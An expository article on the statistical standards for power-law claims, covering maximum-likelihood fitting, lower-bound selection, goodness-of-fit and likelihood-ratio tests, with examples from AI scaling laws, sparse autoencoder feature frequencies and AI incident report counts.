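# Statistical standards for power-law claims about AI scaling, activations and incidents

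## What a power-law claim says

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If y = C·x^(−k), then doubling x multiplies y by 2^(−k), whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million. Scientists have long reported power laws for the sizes of cities, earthquakes and personal fortunes. AI researchers now report them for AI systems and the incidents involving them.

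*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, falls in proportion to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) raised to the power −0.076. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) studies features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. It reports that the frequency with which features fire follows an approximate power law with an exponent between 1.00 and 1.20. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and reports a power-law tail in the number of reports per incident, with an exponent of about 2.53.

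These exponents are not comparable. The 0.076 describes a curve, the range from 1.00 to 1.20 comes from a plot of sizes against ranks, and the 2.53 is one of a distribution's two exponents, but it is unclear which.

### Distributions and curves

A distribution claim is about how often values of each size occur, and its data are a single column of numbers, such as the number of reports per incident. A curve claim is about how one quantity changes with another, so its data are pairs, such as a model's parameter count and its loss. Newman makes the same distinction in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* when he sets aside Newton's law of gravity. Gravity falls off with the square of distance, which is a power law, but it does not describe a statistical distribution.

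Regression suits the curve claim. Experimenters choose the model sizes, train a model at each and measure its loss. The number of models they trained at each size has no bearing on the claim. The claim depends on the gap between each measured loss and the curve, and regression searches for the curve that keeps those gaps small. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the last step of estimating a scaling law as fitting a parametric curve to a set of (scale, loss) pairs.

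The vertical axis of a distribution plot comes from counting how many observations fall at each size, and that changes the statistics. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) lists problems with fitting a regression line to such counts on logarithmic axes. The logarithms of the counts do not scatter in the way the usual error formulas assume. Neighboring points on a cumulative plot are not independent, because they share most of their observations. The fitted line also may not describe probabilities that add up to one. The resulting error can be large. When Newman drew a million numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5 and fitted a straight line to their log-log histogram, he got an exponent of 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. The proper test therefore uses the observed sizes directly.

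Curves have a complication of their own. A pure power law would take the loss to zero as models grow, and Kaplan and colleagues already noted that the trend must flatten before then. The form now common adds a floor, the irreducible loss E:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−k)

Here C is model size, data or computing power, and k is the scaling exponent. On log-log axes, only the excess loss, L − E, gives a straight line, so how straight the plot looks depends on the estimate of E. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

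The two kinds of power law may still have a common cause. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes, as an alternative to its own account, the view that loss curves inherit their power laws from the data. If skills or features occur with power-law frequencies and a model learns the common ones first, the remaining loss shrinks as a power of scale. Language statistics predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which agrees with early training, but later training follows a steeper curve with an exponent near one third. On this view the architecture also affects the loss exponent, so a good fit to either the frequencies or the loss curve would not by itself establish a power law in the other.

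### Density, survival function and rank plot

There are three usual ways to draw a power-law distribution, each with its own exponent. The density p(x) gives the relative frequency of values close to x. Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the claim normally starts at a lower bound, x_min:

p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) · (x/x_min)^(−α), for x ≥ x_min

The factor in front makes the total probability equal one, which is possible only if the tail exponent α exceeds 1. (An exponent of 0.076 makes sense for a loss curve, but no unbounded distribution could have it.)

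The survival function P(x) is the share of observations at or above x. Adding up the density from x to infinity raises the power by one:

P(x) = (x/x_min)^(−(α − 1))

For a rank plot, the analyst sorts the n observations above the lower bound from largest to smallest and plots size against position in the list. The observation at rank r has r observations at least as large as itself, counting itself, so P(x) is about r/n. Solving for x gives

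x ≈ x_min · (n/r)^s, with s = 1/(α − 1)

A rank plot is a survival plot with its axes swapped, so its exponent s converts to the density exponent through α = 1 + 1/s. The density, survival and rank plots are all straight lines on logarithmic axes because, for density p(x), survival function P(x) and rank r, ln p(x) equals a constant minus α·ln x, ln P(x) equals a constant minus (α − 1)·ln x, and ln x equals a constant minus s·ln r.

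| Plot | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Steepness | If α = 2.5 | Right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Size | Relative frequency | α | 2.5 | Largest values |
| Survival function | Size | Share at or above that size | α − 1 | 1.5 | Largest values |
| Rank plot | Rank | Size | 1/(α − 1) | 0.67 | Smallest values |

The density exponent, α, is easily confused with the slope of a survival plot, and the mistake has large effects. Zhang and colleagues print 2.53 beside a survival plot without stating which one it is. If it is α, about 3% of the incidents in the tail attract at least ten times as many reports as the tail's lower bound. If it is the slope, α is 3.53 and the share is 0.3%.

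The word "tail" causes a similar confusion. The right-hand end of a survival plot, its tail, holds the large values, while the right-hand end of a rank plot holds the small ones. When Peter and Søgaard report that firing frequencies drop sharply "in the tail", they mean the least-used features. Their rank exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 convert to α between 2.00 and about 1.83, but α describes the tail made up of the most active features, at the left of the rank plot.

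### What the exponent implies

The tail exponent α determines whether the distribution has a finite mean and variance. The mean is the integral of size x times its density, which is proportional to x^(1−α). Integrated out to infinity, this is finite only if α is greater than 2, and the mean is then x_min·(α − 1)/(α − 2). The variance also requires the mean of x², which integrates x^(2−α) and is finite only if α is greater than 3.

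A power law can have an infinite mean even though the average of any actual sample is finite. Newman explains that the average of one sample is then an unreliable guide to the next, because occasionally a single enormous observation dominates the rest. The largest of n observations grows roughly as n^(1/(α−1)). At α = 2.5, a sample a thousand times larger has a maximum about a hundred times larger, and the average still converges. At α = 1.8, Newman's estimate for the intensity of wars, the maximum grows roughly as n^1.25, faster than the number of observations, so the average keeps growing as data accumulate.

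Most reported exponents lie between 2 and 3, where a power law has a finite mean but infinite variance. The exponent of 2.53 for news reports is also in this range, if it is the density exponent. In that case, the standard deviation Zhang and colleagues give, 8.99 reports per incident, would describe their sample correctly but would tend to grow with the dataset for as long as the power law held.

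The moment rules apply only to a power law that continues without limit, but many real quantities have an upper cut-off, a size beyond which the power law stops. For example, a feature cannot fire on more than 100% of the text, so its average firing frequency is finite whatever exponent a rank plot gives.

### The rival distributions

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values more often than any exponential distribution would. Power laws have this property, but so do other distributions, and evidence of a heavy tail is not yet evidence of a power law. These are the usual rivals, with the constants that make the probabilities add up to one left out:

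| Distribution | Density proportional to | Shape of the density on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−λx) | Bends down ever more steeply |
| Log-normal | (1/x)·exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)) | A parabola, nearly straight over a limited range if σ is large |
| Stretched exponential | x^(β−1)·exp(−λx^β) | Bends down, slowly if β is small |
| Power law with exponential cut-off | x^(−α)·e^(−λx) | Nearly straight at first, then bends down around x = 1/λ |

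The stretched exponential is heavy-tailed only when β is below 1; at β = 1 it is the ordinary exponential. The cut-off form is a pure power law when λ is zero.

The log-normal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed, is the hardest rival to tell from a power law. The slope of its density on log-log axes is −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ². With σ = 4, that slope steepens by only 0.14 for each tenfold increase in x, which the noise in a modest sample easily hides. But the log-normal, like the other three rivals, has a finite mean and variance for all parameter values. An infinite mean therefore comes from choosing the power-law form, not from the wide spread of the data.

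Judging by eye does not settle whether data follow a power law or a log-normal. Newman thought that counts of North American bird sightings, which span more than five orders of magnitude across 591 species, probably followed a log-normal. Clauset and colleagues, including Newman, later tested sighting counts from the same survey and could not rule out either distribution.

How much the exact form of the distribution matters depends on the purpose. An engineer planning network capacity may need to know only that very large loads occur. Someone who wants to infer the mechanism behind the data, or estimate the odds of an event larger than any on record, needs to know the form.

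### Likelihood, p-value and bootstrap

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data (for continuous quantities, the product of the densities at the observed values). Suppose the lower bound is 1 and the sample consists of the values 1, 2 and 4. Power laws with α = 2 and α = 3 both give a likelihood of 1/64, or 0.0156. The likelihood peaks between them at 0.0187, when α = 2.44, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. With only three observations, the peak is so low and broad that the estimate is very unreliable; more data would make it more precise. Researchers can also use likelihoods to compare forms, by checking whether the best power law or the best log-normal makes the same data more probable.

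When a power law is tested on its own, the p-value is how often a true power law would, by chance, produce a sample at least as far from it as the real sample is. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when the p-value is 0.1 or less. A high p-value is much weaker evidence for the power law than it looks, because a small sample can easily produce one whatever the true distribution. It is also not the probability that the power law is true. When two models are compared, the p-value instead measures how easily chance could produce the observed difference in likelihood, and a small value means that the data favor one of them.

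The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the fit on randomly drawn data. With 500 incidents, an analyst draws 500 at random from the list, allowing repeats, and redoes the whole fit on the new list. After a thousand rounds, the spread of the thousand exponents indicates how far the original estimate might be off. For a scaling law, the analyst can resample training runs instead. A variant draws the new data from the fitted model. Both versions fit the same formula in every round, so a narrow spread is not evidence that the formula is right.

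### Beyond the observed range

When two forms fit equally well, the choice between them often doesn't matter within the range of the data. Clauset and colleagues warn that the two may give enormously different answers when extrapolated.

A power law and a log-normal can be hard to tell apart in a small sample but predict very different numbers of extreme events. For example, take a power law with α = 2.5 and a log-normal with σ = 2 and μ = −4.23, with sizes measured in multiples of the lower bound. In a sample of 100 tail observations, the power law predicts that about 35 will be more than twice the lower bound and the log-normal predicts 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both predict about three observations above ten times the bound. Above a hundred times the bound, the power law predicts more than three times as many events as the log-normal. Above a thousand times, it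 predicts about 32 events per million tail observations, while the log-normal predicts fewer than one.

Two scaling laws can fit the same data almost equally well but make very different predictions beyond its range, even when they use the same equation with different parameter values. Mlodozeniec and Frei built a synthetic set of training results and found two such laws whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the best possible. Extended to 300 times the range of the training data, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss.

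## Fitting a power law to a set of measurements and testing the fit

Researchers usually fit and test a power-law distribution with the procedure of Clauset and colleagues. Bhattacharya, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of the PLFit estimator for power-law data*, call it the method of choice in research on complex systems. The procedure estimates the tail exponent α by maximum likelihood, chooses the lower bound x_min above which the data most closely follow a power law, and then tests whether the data deviate from the fitted power law by more than chance would explain. Data that pass this test still need to be compared with other distributions.

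In practice, software finds the exponent and the lower bound together, because each candidate bound has its own best-fitting exponent. The exponent is easier to explain first, assuming the analyst already knows the lower bound.

### The exponent and its error

The analyst discards every observation below x_min, which leaves n tail observations. Under a power law, the logarithm of their likelihood is

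ln L = n·ln(α − 1) − n·ln x_min − α·Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

A larger α makes observations near the bound more probable, through the first term, and large observations less probable, through the last. The two effects balance where the derivative, n/(α − 1) − Σ ln(x_i/x_min), equals zero. Solving for α gives the estimate:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

The average of ln(x_i/x_min) estimates 1/(α − 1). Statisticians call this average the Hill estimator, and much of the later criticism of the procedure is about how the estimator behaves.

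The standard error depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. The second derivative of ln L is −n/(α − 1)², and the usual large-sample rule turns that into

standard error ≈ (α − 1)/√n

Here is the calculation for ten observations, as multiples of the lower bound:

| x/x_min | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(x/x_min) | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.336 | 0.405 | 0.588 | 0.742 | 0.993 | 1.281 | 1.792 | 2.996 |

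The logarithms add up to 9.41, so α = 1 + 10/9.41 ≈ 2.06, with a standard error of 1.06/√10 ≈ 0.34. The range within two standard errors is about 1.4 to 2.7, which includes power laws with an infinite mean (α ≤ 2) and with a finite mean (α > 2).

The estimate is also slightly too high on average in small samples. Its average over many samples is (nα − 1)/(n − 1), which exceeds the true value by (α − 1)/(n − 1). Using n − 1 in place of n in the formula removes this bias, and here it lowers the estimate from above 2 to 1.96. Since the mean is finite only when α exceeds 2, ten observations are too few to determine whether it is finite here.

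The formula uses logarithms, so a single extreme value has limited influence on α. If the largest observation had been 200 instead of 20, α would have fallen only to 1.85.

### Whole numbers

Many quantities come as whole numbers, including the number of news reports about an incident. The power law for integers is

p(x) = x^(−α)/ζ(α, x_min)

where ζ(α, x_min), the Hurwitz zeta function, is the sum of x^(−α) over all integers from x_min upward. No simple formula gives the best α in this case. A computer has to search for the value that maximizes

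ln L = −n·ln ζ(α, x_min) − α·Σ ln x_i

Clauset and colleagues also give a shortcut, which treats the integers as rounded continuous values. An observation of 6 then stands for anything between 5.5 and 6.5, so the continuous power law has to start half a unit below the bound:

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/(x_min − ½))

In their experiments, the formula with the ½ was accurate to about 1% once x_min reached about 6. The continuous formula without the ½ needed an x_min of about 100 to be as accurate.

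Applying the continuous formula to integer data can give a badly wrong exponent when the lower bound is small. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 integers from a power law with α = 2.5 and x_min = 1. The discrete method estimated α at 2.49, while the continuous formula gave 4.46 with a stated error of only 0.03. About three quarters of the numbers from such a distribution equal 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so they raise n without adding to the sum of logarithms. The half-unit shortcut is also inaccurate at x_min = 1, where it gives about 2.0.

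### Why a line through a histogram fails

Fitting a straight line to a log-log histogram goes back to Pareto's work on wealth in the 19th century. Clauset and colleagues tried this method and several variants on 10,000 continuous values with a true α of 2.5:

| Method | Estimated α | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Line through histogram, equal bins | 1.39 | 0.05 |
| Line through histogram, bins that widen with size | 1.19 | 0.02 |
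| Line through survival function, equal bins | 2.480 | 0.004 |
| Line through survival function, no bins | 2.4869 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 0.02 |

On the integer data, both kinds of histogram gave 1.5.

Most of the error comes from bins in the tail that hold a single value. The equal bins were 0.1 wide, so a bin at size x should hold about 1,500·x^(−2.5) of the 10,000 values. This expected count falls below one at a size of about 19. Roughly 125 values lie beyond that point, scattered over a range of several hundred, and most of the occupied bins there hold exactly one value. The empty bins drop out of the regression because zero has no logarithm, so the right-hand side of the plot is a nearly flat row of points at a height of one observation. Regression gives each of these bins the same weight as a bin with a thousand observations, which makes the fitted line much too shallow.

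Bins that widen with size don't fix this. A single observation represents a lower density in a wider bin, so the row of points now slopes downward, but with a slope of about 1, far from 2.5.

Fitting the line to the survival function works much better on continuous data, because each point uses all the observations above it. The stated standard error of 0.0003 is still far too small, since it would put the true exponent more than 40 standard errors from the estimate. With 10,000 observations, no unbiased method can have a standard error below about 0.015, which is the standard error of maximum likelihood.

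A high r², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, does not show that data follow a power law, because log-normal data can also produce a high r². A low r² would count against a power law, but Clauset and colleagues point out that low values are rare in practice, whatever the true distribution.

### Choosing the lower bound

If x_min is too low, the sample includes observations that do not follow the power law, which bias the estimated exponent. More data shrinks the standard error but does not remove this bias. If x_min is too high, the analyst discards usable observations, and the estimate becomes noisier.

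Setting the lower bound of a power law too low distorts the estimated exponent more than setting it too high. Clauset and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets of 2,500 observations each, from a distribution that follows a power law only above 100. The average estimate moved away from the true exponent quickly as the assumed bound fell below 100, but slowly as it rose above 100. They conclude that it is acceptable to set the bound a little too high.

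Researchers often choose the bound by eye, as the point where the plot starts to look straight. Clauset and colleagues instead use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the survival function of the data and that of the fitted model:

D = max |S(x) − P(x)|, over all x ≥ x_min

S(x) is the observed share of tail observations at or above x, and P(x) is the share the fitted power law predicts. In the ten-value example, the largest gap is at 1.4. Eight of the ten observations are at least that large, and the power law predicts 70%, so D is 0.10.

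The analyst tries each observed value as the lower bound, fits α to the observations at or above it, computes D, and keeps the bound with the smallest D. D tends to be large if the bound is too low, because the data then don't follow a power law, or too high, because the few remaining observations scatter more widely around any curve. In the example, raising the bound to 2.1 leaves five observations. The estimate of α becomes 2.22, its standard error grows to 0.55, and D doubles to 0.20.

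Clauset and colleagues also tested other measures of distance. A reweighted version of D gave very similar results, but the Anderson-Darling statistic, which gives more weight to the extremes, gave a bound that was too high by a factor of ten or more.

The formula for the exponent's standard error, (α − 1)/√n, treats the lower bound x_min as known, so it omits the uncertainty from estimating that bound. The bootstrap includes this uncertainty if the analyst resamples the whole dataset, including the values below x_min, and re-estimates x_min each time. For the frequencies of surnames, Clauset and colleagues report a lower bound of 112,000 ± 41,000 people and 239 ± 215 tail observations. Their exponent is 2.5 ± 0.2, whereas the formula would give an error of about 0.1.

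### Later corrections to the choice of bound

Clauset and colleagues tested their way of choosing the bound on simulated data and left open whether anyone could prove that it works. Bhattacharya and colleagues have since proved that the estimated exponent converges on the true one as the sample grows, for independent data from a wide class of distributions whose tails approach a power law. This result supports using the method on very large samples, but it does not give the size of the error in a particular sample.

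Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, calculated the size of the error for data that follow an exact power law from the smallest observation up, where the best choice is to keep everything. In large samples, the procedure discarded more than a quarter of the data about one time in four, and more than half of it 8.4% of the time. The variance of the estimated exponent was about 88% higher than with all the data, and the typical error was 37% higher.

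The errors also do not follow a normal distribution, so the usual confidence interval is too narrow. In samples of 100 and 1,000, the usual 95% interval excluded the true exponent more than 8% of the time, instead of 5%. For this ideal case, Drees and colleagues give a replacement, α ± 2.74·(α − 1)/√n, where n counts all the observations, not only those the search kept. It excluded the true exponent 4.8% of the time. Real data rarely follow a power law down to the smallest values, so the replacement seldom applies directly, but the warning that the usual interval is too narrow still applies.

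The procedure can also err in the opposite direction, setting the bound too low. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) reports one set of simulated data in which the procedure put the bound far below the true power-law region, and the goodness-of-fit test then wrongly rejected the power law. Drees and colleagues also found simulated networks for which the bound was too low. The direction of the error seems to depend on what the data look like below the true bound, which the analyst doesn't know.

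In *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) instead propose running a goodness-of-fit test at every candidate bound and taking the smallest bound with a p-value above 0.20. This favors keeping more data, but the final p-value is hard to interpret because the analyst selects only from bounds that pass the test. Corral and colleagues acknowledge that this value is not the p-value of the whole procedure.

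The most recent correction concerns whole numbers, where many observations can share the same value. In some versions of the procedure, the cut-off can fall in the middle of a group of equal values. Each extra member of the group kept then adds one to n and nothing to the sum of logarithms, so the exponent rises even though the bound has not moved. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, measured the effect on 3,440 datasets of node degrees, the number of connections each node in a network has. In 9.9% of them, changing how much of the group was kept could move α across 3, the border between finite and infinite variance.

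The discrete version, which Clauset and colleagues recommend for integers, avoids this problem by keeping or dropping each group whole. Wang found that the discrete and continuous fits fell on opposite sides of the same border in 10.6% of the datasets, and that the discrete fit kept a median of 3.7 times as many observations. Even the discrete fit is biased in standard models of growing networks, where the degrees approach a power law only gradually. Wang proves that for the continuous version the bias shrinks no faster than the random error, so a confidence interval can be off-center however large the network is. He derives a correction, but applying it in full requires knowing how the network grew.

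The method used to choose the lower bound can change the results substantially. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 methods and applies most of them to 3,311 daily rainfall totals from Padova. The method of Clauset and colleagues put the bound at 31.6 mm, which left 167 observations. Among comparable methods, the bounds ranged from 13.5 mm, which left 665 observations, to 117.6 mm, which left one. Estimates of once-a-century daily rainfall ranged from 48 to 348 mm.

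Belzile and Davison find no method of choosing the bound entirely satisfactory. They add that most distributions change gradually from their main body to their tail, so there is often no correct bound. Reporting a single exponent at a single bound then leaves out an important part of the uncertainty. A claim is more convincing if the exponent stays about the same over a range of reasonable bounds.

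### The goodness-of-fit test

Any set of positive numbers has a best-fitting power law, including numbers that come from something quite different. To find out whether the fit is plausible, Clauset and colleagues compare the real data with simulated data that truly follow the fitted power law:

1. Fit α and x_min to the real data and record the distance D.
2. Create a simulated dataset with the same total number of observations. For each observation, draw from the fitted power law with probability n_tail/n_total, where n_tail is the number of real observations at or above x_min and n_total is the number of all real observations. Otherwise, copy a random real observation from below x_min.
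3. Fit a new α and a new x_min to the simulated data, and compute D between these data and their own fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a larger D than the real data.

To draw a value x from the power law, the computer picks a random number r between 0 and 1 and calculates x = x_min·(1 − r)^(−1/(α − 1)). For example, if α = 2.5 and r = 0.9, x is 4.6 times x_min.

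Statisticians call such a simulation semi-parametric because one part comes from a formula and the other from the data. The simulation needs the copied observations because step 3 includes a search for the lower bound. Without them, the simulated data would follow a power law from their smallest value up, and the lower bound would be easier to find than in the real data.

Each simulated dataset needs its own fit. The real D is small partly because the analyst adjusted α and x_min to the real data. If the simulated datasets were all compared with the original power law, they would lack this advantage, so their distances would be larger and the p-value would be too high. The p-values in standard tables for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test are also wrong here, because they assume a model that was not fitted to the data.

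The p-value is a proportion of M simulated datasets, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/M), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/(2√M). Keeping the error to at most ε for any p therefore requires at least 1/(4ε²) datasets, or 2,500 for two reliable decimal digits (ε = 0.01). Near the decision threshold of p = 0.1, 2,500 datasets give a standard error of 0.006. With 100 datasets it is 0.03, which is too large to separate a p-value of 0.08 from one of 0.12.

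Many researchers use a p-value threshold of 0.05 instead of the 0.1 used by Clauset and colleagues. The lower threshold is more lenient here because the power law is the hypothesis being tested, so more datasets pass. Even a well-calibrated test at 0.1 will wrongly reject about one in ten datasets that do follow a power law.

A p-value above 0.1 means only that the test has not ruled out the power law. The test does not compare the power law with other distributions, so a log-normal might fit as well or better. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of 100 or fewer values from log-normal and exponential distributions also had average p-values above 0.1. A p-value of 0.9 is hardly stronger support than 0.3, because p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the power law is true. The ten values in the example would pass easily, since most samples of ten from a true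 power law have a D above 0.10.

Free software carries out most of this procedure. Gillespie's R package *poweRlaw* (currently version 1.0.0) has separate functions to choose the lower bound (`estimate_xmin`), bootstrap the uncertainty (`bootstrap`) and run the goodness-of-fit test (`bootstrap_p`). The Python package *powerlaw* (currently version 2.0.0) has a basic example on its PyPI page that shows how to obtain α and x_min and compare the power law with a log-normal, but omits the procedure's goodness-of-fit test. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) adapts the procedure for data that exist only as counts in ranges, such as "10 to 99 deaths".

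### Observations that depend on one another

The likelihood, the standard error and the simulated datasets all assume that the observations are independent. Observations are often dependent, though. For example, a large earthquake sets off others, and a writer's choice of one word affects the next. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (Gerlach and Altmann, 2019) shows that such dependence can make the test reject a true power law.

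One study built a random process whose values follow an exact power law in the long run, but each value depends on the one before. At a threshold of 0.05, the goodness-of-fit test should have rejected about 5% of the samples, but it rejected nearly all the large ones. When neighboring values are related, a long sample contains less information than its length suggests, and its distribution strays further from the true curve than it would if the values were independent. The test compares the sample with independent simulated data, so the extra distance looks like evidence against the power law.

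One remedy for correlated observations is to estimate how far apart two of them must be to be effectively independent, divide the sample size by that gap, shuffle the data and test random subsamples of the reduced size. In an artificial sample of 100,000 values, the gap was 407 observations, which left about 245 independent ones. Subsamples up to that size failed the test 5% of the time, the expected rate.

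The correction also changed conclusions about real data. When Gerlach and Altmann treated the magnitudes of 59,555 earthquakes in Southern California as independent, the data failed a test of the Gutenberg-Richter law, the standard law of earthquake sizes, but they passed after the correction. The numbers of connections between networks on the internet failed a test of the power law both with and without the correction.

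A small p-value is therefore evidence against the power law and independence taken together, and the test alone does not show which assumption is wrong. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) makes the same argument when discussing published rejections of power laws. Dependence also makes the exponent look more precise than it is. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so computing it from 100,000 observations when the effective number is 245 makes it about twenty times too small.

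## Comparing the power law with other distributions

A power law can pass the goodness-of-fit test and still fit the data worse than another distribution. Clauset and colleagues tested a power law on the number of calls that AT&T's long-distance customers received in one day. It passed easily, with a p-value of 0.63, but a log-normal fitted the same observations significantly better. Researchers find such cases by fitting both distributions to the same tail observations and comparing the likelihoods.

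### The likelihood ratio and its p-value

Let p₁ be the density of the best-fitting power law and p₂ that of the best-fitting rival. At each tail observation x_i, the log-likelihoods differ by

d_i = ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)

The sum of these differences over all n tail observations is the log-likelihood ratio:

R = Σ d_i = ln(L₁/L₂)

R is positive if the power law makes the data more probable and negative if the rival does. The sign could be due to chance, so the analyst also needs to know how much R would vary from sample to sample. Because R is a sum of n independent terms, it is roughly normally distributed in large samples, with a standard deviation of ω√n, where

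ω² = (1/n)·Σ(d_i − d̄)²

and d̄ is the average of the d_i. If the two models were equally close to the true distribution, R would be zero on average. The probability of a value at least as far from zero as the observed one would be

p = erfc(|R|/(ω√(2n)))

where erfc is the complementary error function, which most statistical software includes. Dividing R by its standard deviation gives a normalized ratio, z = R/(ω√n), and p falls below 0.1 when z is above 1.64 or below −1.64.

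This calculation treats the two densities as fixed, although the analyst fitted both to the same data. The economist Quang Vuong proved that the calculation still works in large samples if the analyst fits both by maximum likelihood and neither family of distributions contains the other.

The ten values from the previous section can serve as an example, with the exponential as the rival. The best exponential above the lower bound has λ = 0.32, and the differences are:

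| x/x_min | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_i | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.30 | −0.61 | −0.90 | 1.08 |

The power law fits better near the lower bound and at the largest value, and the exponential fits better in between. R is 2.64, so the power law makes the ten values e^2.64, or 14, times more probable than the exponential does. But ω is 0.66, which gives R a standard deviation of 2.09, a z of 1.26 and a p-value of about 0.21. Ten values are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate, but they clearly don't establish which distribution is better.

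Clauset and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1 for p. If p is below 0.1, the data favor the power law when R is positive and the rival distribution when R is negative. If p is 0.1 or more, the comparison is inconclusive.

Ignoring the p-value can lead to misclassification. Clauset and colleagues drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes from a power law and from a log-normal, and classified each sample by the sign of R alone. The error rate was high at moderate sample sizes. When they counted only errors with a p-value below 0.05, the rate fell to a few per thousand. Even a very large likelihood ratio can be inconclusive. *Powerlaw* (Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz, 2013) compared a power law with an exponential for the number of people affected by US electricity blackouts. R was 12.8, which makes the data about 350,000 times more probable under the power law, but the p-value was 0.15. A few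 very large blackouts can contribute most of R, and another sample might not contain them.

### When one model contains the other

The power law with exponential cut-off includes the pure power law as the case λ = 0, which makes the two models nested. The larger family always fits at least as well, so R is never positive.

Vuong's normal approximation also fails here. If the data come from a pure power law, the estimate of λ approaches zero as the sample grows, and the two fitted densities become the same. The d_i and ω then shrink toward zero, so R/ω approaches 0/0. Clauset and colleagues instead compare 2|R| with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for the extra parameter. With this test, p is below 0.1 when |R| exceeds 1.35.

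A nested comparison can either favor the cut-off or give no evidence that one is needed. Alstott and colleagues illustrate this with the number of connections of each neuron in the worm *C. elegans*. A power law fits these counts significantly better than an exponential, but a cut-off is plausible because each neuron has a limited number of others to connect to. R for the power law against the cut-off form is −0.08, with a p-value of 0.69, so the comparison gives no evidence that a cut-off is needed but does not rule one out.

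### Information criteria and held-out data

Two common alternatives to Vuong's test add a penalty for the number of fitted parameters, k:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

A lower AIC or BIC score is better. Above a given lower bound, a power law has one parameter, while the log-normal, the stretched exponential and the power law with a cut-off have two. A two-parameter model therefore has a lower AIC than the power law if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. It has a lower BIC if the increase is more than (ln n)/2, which is 2.3 for 100 tail observations and 3.5 for 1,000. The usual version of Vuong's test has no penalty for extra parameters, and Alstott and colleagues point out that the second parameter gives these alternatives an advantage.

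AIC and BIC rank the models but have no built-in way to mark a comparison as inconclusive. For the ten values above, the power law scores 5.3 points better than the exponential on both criteria, although the difference is not statistically significant under the likelihood-ratio test.

A third approach fits each model to part of the data and computes its likelihood on the rest. An extra parameter then helps only if it improves predictions. With heavy-tailed data, the result can depend on which part contains the few largest observations, so analysts should repeat the comparison over many random splits. None of these comparisons tests whether the best model fits the data well.

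### Why the log-normal is hard to exclude

The gradual steepening of the log-normal on log-log axes follows from the logarithm of its density:

ln p(x) = constant − ln x − (ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)

Differentiating with respect to ln x gives the slope, which without its minus sign is

1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²

Over two decades (a hundredfold range), ln x increases by 4.6, so the slope increases by 4.6/σ². That is 1.15 for σ = 2 but only 0.51 for σ = 3. The bend is also hard to detect because few observations fall in the upper part of the range. If α = 2.5, about 3% of the tail lies in the second decade or beyond.

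More data do not fully solve the problem, because the power law is itself a limiting case of the log-normal. Above a lower bound, the log-normal density is proportional to

(x/x_min)^(−a)·exp(−b·[ln(x/x_min)]²), with b = 1/(2σ²)

Here a is the slope at the lower bound and b measures the curvature. As σ goes to infinity, b approaches zero and the distribution becomes a power law with exponent a. Pueyo (2014), in *Algorithm for the maximum likelihood estimation of the parameters*, recommends fitting with parameters of this kind because the usual μ and σ diverge when the data are close to a power law.

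A log-normal with unrestricted μ and σ can therefore match the likelihood of any power law arbitrarily closely, so R should never be clearly positive. When a published comparison favors the power law over the log-normal, either the software restricted μ and σ or its search stopped too early. A restriction may be sensible, since a log-normal with a very large σ is practically a power law, but the result then excludes only log-normals within the restriction.

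The useful thing to test for is curvature, and Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, give a more powerful test for it. They divide each observation by the lower bound and take the logarithm. Under a power law, these logarithms are exponentially distributed, so their standard deviation equals their mean. Under a log-normal, they follow a normal distribution with its left side cut off, and their standard deviation is smaller than their mean. The test rejects the power law if the ratio of standard deviation to mean is too far below 1. For the ten values above, the ratio is about 0.9. Under a true power law it would vary by about 1/√n, or 0.3, so there is no evidence of curvature.

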